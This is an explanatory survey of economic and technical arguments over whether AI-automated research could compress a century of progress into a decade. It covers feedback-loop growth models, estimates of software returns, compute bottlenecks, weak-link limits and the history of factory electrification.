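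Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes ten thousand years of accelerating growth to a feedback loop in which labor, capital and technology could all accumulate together, until richer people began having fewer children. AI that did research could restore the loop, because extra output would buy computers to act as extra researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise notes that limits set by human fertility might not hold once machines can substitute for human labor. History offers some support for the idea that such a loop accelerates growth, but it can't show how fast an AI-driven loop would run, because every past cycle was limited by the time children take to grow up.

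Christiano thinks AI could bring something like the shift to farming, with a small automated part of the economy outgrowing the rest. If that part doubles every one to two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. It would take 7 to 13 years to grow from a thousandth of the economy to a tenth, compared with 6,000 years at the farmers' doubling time.

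## How could a century of progress fit into a decade?

History can't settle how fast an AI-driven loop would run, so arguments for a compressed transformation start from how quickly AI could expand the supply of research work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably get through a century of technological progress in less than ten years. On Cotra's yardstick, that is at least ten years of progress per year, kept up for a decade. At ten times the actual speed, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

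The argument has four premises: human research effort grows slowly, AI research effort grows very fast, AI will come to substitute for human researchers, and the resulting growth is large enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### Counting researchers

Human research effort is the number of researchers times their average productivity. It grows by about 4 percent a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years.

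MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. The computing power available for running finished models, called inference compute, grows about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of work each unit of that compute can do, at a fixed level of ability, grows about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times as fast as the growth of human research effort, comparing yearly growth of 2,400% with 4%. Comparing doubling times instead gives a ratio of about 80.

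The tenfold figure is probably too high for this purpose. It comes mainly from prices. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. But prices also fall because chips improve and sellers compete, and the 2.5-fold figure already covers the growth in computing power. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the yearly gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold. At that rate, AI research effort grows 7.5-fold a year and doubles every four months.

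Such growth makes little difference while AI does a negligible share of research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, its growth largely determines how fast total research effort grows. Suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. If their number grows 25-fold a year, they match the world's roughly ten million human researchers after 17 months and the whole human population after three and a half years. If it grows fivefold a year, they reach the same milestones after just under three years and about seven years. Developers could also use some of the gain to run smarter systems instead of more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would often help more, since the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

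The third premise can be more demanding than headcounts suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the worst of this problem because their fast decade begins only when AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. They expect this within two decades and consider it quite possible within one. Tadepalli's objection therefore applies more to when the fast decade starts than to how fast it is.

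### Diminishing returns

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for two reasons. People make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Economists call these effects "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse put both into a standard growth model and conclude that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or about 1.9-fold a year.

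A rough calculation gives a similar number. At 4 percent a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many researchers at every stage, so by the end effort has to be 500 times its starting level. The requirement is higher if researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.4-fold, going ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many researchers, and effort has to reach 5,000 times its starting level.

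Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments to run. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten.

| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress, from thinking alone | 1.9-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed with the allowance for experiments | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
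| AI research effort, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

One passage in the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in its table multiply to ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

The tenfold allowance is a guess, and much depends on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a small allowance by pointing out that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could amount to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Abundant AI labor could also design experiments with extreme care, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, which fits the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list. AI has produced a proof that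 solutions to the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can become infinite within a finite time, and has helped to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But a century of progress in mathematics and software alone would change daily life much less than the century after 1925 did, when people also got antibiotics, jet aircraft and high-yield crops. Average progress across fields can therefore meet the century-in-a-decade standard without transforming society the way farming or industry did.

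### Compression without self-improvement

In the conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as a power shortage stops training runs from getting any bigger. The scenario assumes no recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Better algorithms still make each chip 2.5 times as productive every year, and inference compute doubles every year, so research effort grows fivefold a year. In the model, that is enough for more than three hundred years of progress in a decade. Companies would only have to keep buying chips and improving algorithms, somewhat more slowly than they do now.

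A post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the claim to a world in which computing power stops growing. Efficiency gains alone, at 2.5-fold a year, would compound to about 10,000-fold in ten years, which is barely enough to support the claim.

Those efficiency gains may also depend on ever larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for training runs at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the most extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms stop helping once training runs stop growing. In a milder version, efficiency keeps growing 1.5-fold a year. With inference compute doubling yearly, that still gives a 59,000-fold increase in ten years, about six times the requirement.

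The argument that a century of progress could fit into a decade holds up fairly well even if AI research effort grows more slowly. It is more vulnerable to doubts about whether AI can replace researchers in every kind of work, and about how much slow experiments limit overall progress.

### The software feedback loop

Automating AI research itself could make progress faster still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems expand the workforce available for AI research, and this larger workforce builds even better AI systems. Many technologies have such loops. Better chips, for example, run the software engineers use to design the next chips. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the gains from each round of the loop outweigh the extra effort needed for the next.

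Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let S be all the research effort so far. Suppose that each doubling of S brings *r* doublings of A. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, the effort supplied each month is proportional to A:

A ∝ Sʳ and dS/dt ∝ A

To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, while the AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

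2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The factor is 0.71 for *r* = 2 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. The table shows both cases for a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterward | Months it takes, *r* = 2 | Total months, *r* = 2 | Months it takes, *r* = 0.7 | Total months, *r* = 0.7 |
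|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 16 | 28 |
| 3rd | 8 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 22 | 50 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.0 | 33.7 | 39 | 118 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 0.5 | 39.7 | 174 | 642 |

With *r* = 2, the total approaches a limit of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, as doublings are added. With *r* = 0.7, efficiency keeps rising, but a thousandfold gain takes more than 53 years. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/*r*), which has the same form as the equation Roodman fitted to world output. An *r* of 2 corresponds to an exponent B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55.

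Software can't go through infinitely many doublings in 41 months, because a finite number of chips can do only a finite amount of useful work. Practical obstacles would appear earlier. The tenth doubling in the table takes 16 days, and in that time the AI researchers would have to find the improvements, test them and train new models that use them. But Eth and Davidson argue in a summary of their research on the software loop that these steps could get steadily faster too, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

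Some kinds of software are also close to their maximum efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. Parts that AI improves slowly can also limit overall progress. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, eliminating the computing used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot yet improve use most of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues note that hyperbolic growth in finite systems usually bends into an S-curve well before the singularity.

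AI software as a whole may be far from its limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* very roughly estimates that language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings in efficiency, which would all fit within the 41 months if *r* = 2. A limit at that level would restrict how far the acceleration went but would hardly slow it beforehand.

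### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* from past progress by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives an estimate of 1.07 for *r*.

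This ratio builds on two earlier papers. Eth and Davidson (2025) found values between 1 and 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Ege Erdil and colleagues had estimated *r* for computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did so for language models and computer vision. The last column below applies the formula to each estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

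| Source | Field | *r* (range) | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 21 years |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 8 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 3.5 years |
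| Eth and Davidson | several | 1–4 | 2.5–10 years |

Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly 50%. How far *r* exceeds 1 matters as much as whether it does. With *r* = 1.07, the infinite series of doublings takes about 23 years, so a mathematical "explosion" would look much like ordinary exponential growth for years.

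The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency grows, and published figures for this differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's measure of research effort is incomplete because it counts only staff, and AI companies have also been buying far more computing power for experiments. If the extra experiments produced much of the progress, extra thinking on fixed hardware would achieve less than these values of *r* suggest.

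### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas on chips, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips doesn't grow. A larger workforce could still choose better experiments or learn from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labor can replace computing power.

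They collected figures on wages, staff, computing prices and training runs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. From these they estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and abundant AI labor can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research effort no matter how much labor is added.

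When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing power and thinking strong substitutes. They then counted how many experiments near the size of the best models each company could run, because a realistic test of a new idea takes more computing power as the best models get larger. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

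The two results differ because they use different prices for computing, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending on wages fell, as happens when one input can replace another. The price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Since the wage share still fell, companies evidently could not use staff in place of experiments.

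Neither number is reliable. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

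In theory, the condition for an explosion depends on how easily computing power can substitute for labor. If the two are substitutes, *r* has to exceed 1. If they are complements, each discovery has to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In the intermediate case, with an elasticity of exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research costs. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. *r* would then have to exceed about 3, which is above every central estimate in the table.

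The disagreement is about whether researchers must test ideas at close to full scale. Even if they could learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model would remain if that ratio stayed fixed. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests.

### When AI does only part of the research

The *r* condition assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that and also requires the share of research tasks that only humans can do to shrink fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and total research effort soon stops growing.

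To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Based on how long people take on the tasks in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The resulting measure of returns has a central estimate of 3.45, well above the required value of 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, at 1.07, is therefore the likelier bottleneck. Both requirements hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

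Cunningham and colleagues avoid modeling tasks altogether. They ask whether progress would accelerate if growth in human labor and computing power stopped. It would if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of AI ability) × (points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The return to research is essentially *r*, which they set to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

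For a rough comparison, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold uplift from a more recent model. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

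Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. At *r* = 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 percent per point, which the reported 9 percent would exceed. Either of the calculation's two least certain inputs could change the answer, so it does not show that the loop is safely below the threshold.

Even a real acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that help to improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. AI could get rapidly better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding, optimization and parts of mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work for lack of suitable data. Software efficiency would then accelerate without speeding up economic output, at least until the narrow gains led to something more general, such as a method for learning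 from very few examples.

### Software, technology and industry

The acceleration could go through three stages, which differ in what has to be built before progress can continue.

| Stage | What speeds up | What it needs | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI's ability and efficiency on existing chips | new algorithms and models | months to a few years if *r* is well above 1; decades if it is close to 1 |
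| Technology | discovery and invention in all fields | experiments, instruments, laboratories | under ten years for a century of progress |
| Industry | physical production | robots, factories, mines, power plants | a gradual start, then doublings every few years or months |

The stages can overlap, and an early one does not guarantee the next. A narrow software explosion might leave most technology unchanged. Conversely, in the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the technology stage occurs without a software explosion.

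*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how the stages reinforce one another. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. This can happen even if no single loop is strong enough alone, so an *r* slightly below 1 in software wouldn't rule out explosive growth.

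*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists' account for general readers, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates an equal share in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much less. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years.

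These results assume that abundant output from automated tasks can partly make up for scarce output from the others. In a simple economy where people do all the work, if AI made 13 percent of tasks a million times as productive, total output would rise about sixfold under this assumption. If the tasks could not replace one another at all, AI could at most free 13 percent of the workers to help with the rest, and output would rise by 15 percent. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they find that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which makes the speed of automation more important than any fixed percentage. They also note that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades before its growth explodes.

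The economists Trammell and Korinek give more weight to automating production than to automating research. In their review of growth models, fully automating production raises the growth rate sharply even if people still do all the research, because machines can then build more machines. Automating research speeds up this change but may not cause it on its own. For most of industrial history, adding machines without adding workers has brought smaller and smaller gains, because each machine needed someone to run it. Robots that could do nearly all skilled physical work would remove that limit.

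MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the industrial stage to begin gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots and the factories that make them. AI could shorten this phase by designing the machines and directing human workers. Judging by how long it takes to build factories and robots today, they think output could then double every few years or even months. They see evidence that even faster growth is physically possible in some organisms, which copy themselves within days or weeks, but they don't claim to know the peak rate.

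Sunlight could supply enough energy for many doublings. Humanity uses the equivalent of about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and capturing the light that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would raise energy use a hundredfold. That is between six and seven doublings, which would take about 20 years at three years each, or just over three years at six months each. Part of the new power and industrial capacity would go into making and running more chips, so the amount of hardware, which is assumed to be fixed in the software stage, would start to grow as well.

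## What would spread the change over decades?

A century of progress in ten years requires nearly every step of research and production to speed up. If AI speeds up most steps and leaves a few as slow as before, the slow ones soon take up most of the time. Most arguments that the change would take decades start from this point, but people disagree about which steps would stay slow and for how long.

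### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can help with steps that take 90 of them. If AI makes those steps ten times as fast, they take 9 days. The other steps still take 10, so the project takes 19 days and is 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its steps in no time at all, the project would take 10 days, so the overall speed-up can never exceed tenfold. In general, when a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

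1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors. With *s* at 0.9, raising *k* from 10 to 100 takes the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 9.2, and raising it to a million still leaves the speed-up just under 10. Increasing the share of work that is sped up has a far larger effect. With *k* at 100, going from 90 to 99 percent of the work raises the speed-up from about 9-fold to about 50-fold. AI would therefore have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work behind physical technology to produce ten years of progress per year on Cotra's yardstick.

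The formula assumes people keep doing the same mix of steps. If thinking became nearly free, a laboratory might run a thousand simulations to avoid one experiment, spending less time on the slow step. The limit's effect on a whole economy depends on how much people can rearrange work in this way.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow steps "weak links" because they limit the whole process, as the weakest link limits a chain. Economists also use the term "O-ring model", after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times as productive,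 and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of the whole economy. Output depends on many tasks, all of them essential, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how well plenty of one task's output makes up for a shortage of another's. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of

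(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the upper limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all human work, a third of the economy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
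| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti suggest that AI could do roughly half of all human work if it mastered everything a remote worker does at a computer. Automating all that work perfectly would make the economy only about a fifth larger at their preferred σ. But this calculation pessimistically assumes that the displaced workers and equipment stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and output would rise to 1.8 times its original level, a big gain but less than a doubling. The result depends much more on σ, as the last row of the table shows.

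Jones and Tonetti draw their evidence from American automation since 1950. They had an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. Across private business, the share of tasks that machines do rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining these shares with national accounts, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total-factor productivity. Most of that growth came from moving more tasks onto machines, because the weak links soon limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

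Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They run the model forward in two versions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. Growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but that takes far longer than a century. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. This version starts at 4.2 percent growth instead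 of the actual 2 percent, so it is best read as a high-end scenario within the model.

In both versions, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links, so the main dispute is over when full automation will arrive. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Past automation is a weak guide to the date, because engineers had to design a machine or write a program for each new task, whereas an AI able to learn any remote job would take over many tasks at once. But Jones and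 Tonetti write that people will probably keep doing some work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten.

Weak links may delay harm less than they delay economic growth. Jones notes that damage may need only one link to fail, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system long before AI had made the economy grow faster.

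### From a new method to a changed workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its abilities improve very fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They attribute the delay to four stages that a new method has to pass through, each with its own speed limit.

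| Stage | What has to happen | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | researchers find better AI methods | computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | companies turn methods into reliable products | learning from real use; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | people start using the products and change their habits | time to learn where the products help and where they fail |
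| Reorganization, or diffusion | firms, professions and governments change their structures and rules | training, new laws and agreement among many people |

Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in harder conditions, where they collect better data to improve the software further. But that loop has taken more than two decades because each round could be only slightly riskier than the last.

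Testing can also miss serious faults. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about people, such as setting insurance rates or predicting crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old.

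Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a large part of the economy will ever be automated all at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, so the set of valuable tasks keeps changing. In terms of the weak-link argument, these new human tasks become the weak links.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines a stronger claim in the essay, that each advance in AI must wait for people to deploy the previous one widely. That would be true if AI could learn messy work only by doing it. But an AI that becomes extremely good at work such as coding may acquire general skills, such as planning and noticing its own errors, that carry over to other jobs with little feedback. If they carry over well, AI developers could skip many of the slow rounds of learning, though customers would still have to trust the result.

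The blogger Scott Alexander was surprised that the original essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, so the bottleneck is elsewhere.

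They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also reject a middle ground between their view and scenarios of imminent superintelligence, and think that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. They told critics who asked about 2027 that it would look much like 2025, but someone who expects rapid change in the 2030s could accept the same forecast. Their thesis allows for fast progress in AI's abilities, so new breakthroughs do not count against it. Evidence about how people use AI, and what they change in order to use it, is a better test.

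### Why electrification took forty years

The usual historical example of a long delay is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David made it famous around 1990 with *Computer and Dynamo*, an essay on why computers had done so little for measured productivity. The dates below come from History News Network's retelling of David's argument for general readers, an online summary called *The Dynamo & the Computer*, and David and Wright's later *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

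| Date | American industry, unless stated |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Electric light bulbs are available |
| 1881 | Generating stations operate in New York and London |
| 1899 | Electric motors supply under 5% of factories' mechanical power |
| 1919 | Electricity supplies just over 50% |
| 1919–1929 | Manufacturing productivity grows by more than 5% a year, after about three decades below 1% |
| 1929 | Electricity supplies nearly 80% |

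In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Since power was hard to carry far this way, builders stacked the factory on several floors around the engine and placed machines wherever the shafts could reach. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American industry moved from this arrangement to individual electric motors between 1880 and 1930.

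At first, owners kept the shafts and turned sections of them with electric motors, a system called group drive. It saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter and single-story, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and workers could change one department without stopping the whole plant. According to David and Wright, the new layouts saved on buildings and equipment as well as labor.

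Much of the delay was a matter of profit. It rarely paid to tear down a working steam-era factory to get better motors, and electricity remained expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional power companies with large central stations began to cut their prices. New state regulation had helped these companies escape the control of individual towns and attract investors. During the factory-building boom of the 1920s, firms could design new plants for unit drive from the start.

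David and Wright think that technology alone can't explain the surge that followed. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers stayed longer, which suited factories where one careless person could interrupt production. The forty-year lag therefore reflects one country's politics, prices and labor markets as well as the time people needed to learn to use motors.

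When the gains came, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, and manufacturing productivity rose by 76 percent over the decade. Productivity rose by only 14 percent in farming, and by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. So even a sudden surge in one large sector produced a much smaller rise in the national average.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, generalizes from this case. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new buildings, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits, and putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead. David calls this "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age.

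### Does software spread faster?

AI doesn't need new wiring, since most offices already have computers and internet connections. Anthropic (2025) found in an Economic Index report that 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach a level of adoption that AI reached in two, and electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. The report attributes AI's faster spread partly to its ease of use, since people can type or speak to it.

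Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults within three years of the first mass-market product, but they were expensive, and their buyers may have used them much more than people use generative AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels as if it is spreading faster than earlier technologies. People had years to get used to the internet while prices fell and connections improved, but now they must decide whether to use a new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

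These figures describe different stages, so both sides could be right. Instant delivery does remove part of the old delay. Electricity took about 38 years to go from the first generating stations to half of factory power, and the productivity surge began almost immediately afterward. A technology that reaches every office at once could eliminate many of those years, but not all of them, since owners were slow to buy motors partly because motors added little to a factory built for steam. The figures from 2024 and 2025 also measure AI mainly as a helper that people consult. People would need to change their habits much less to use an AI that completes whole jobs by itself, but they would need to be more willing to hand the work over.

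### Cowen's half a percentage point

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself. But in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimates that AI will raise economic growth by only half a percentage point a year, a number he calls "very much a guess".

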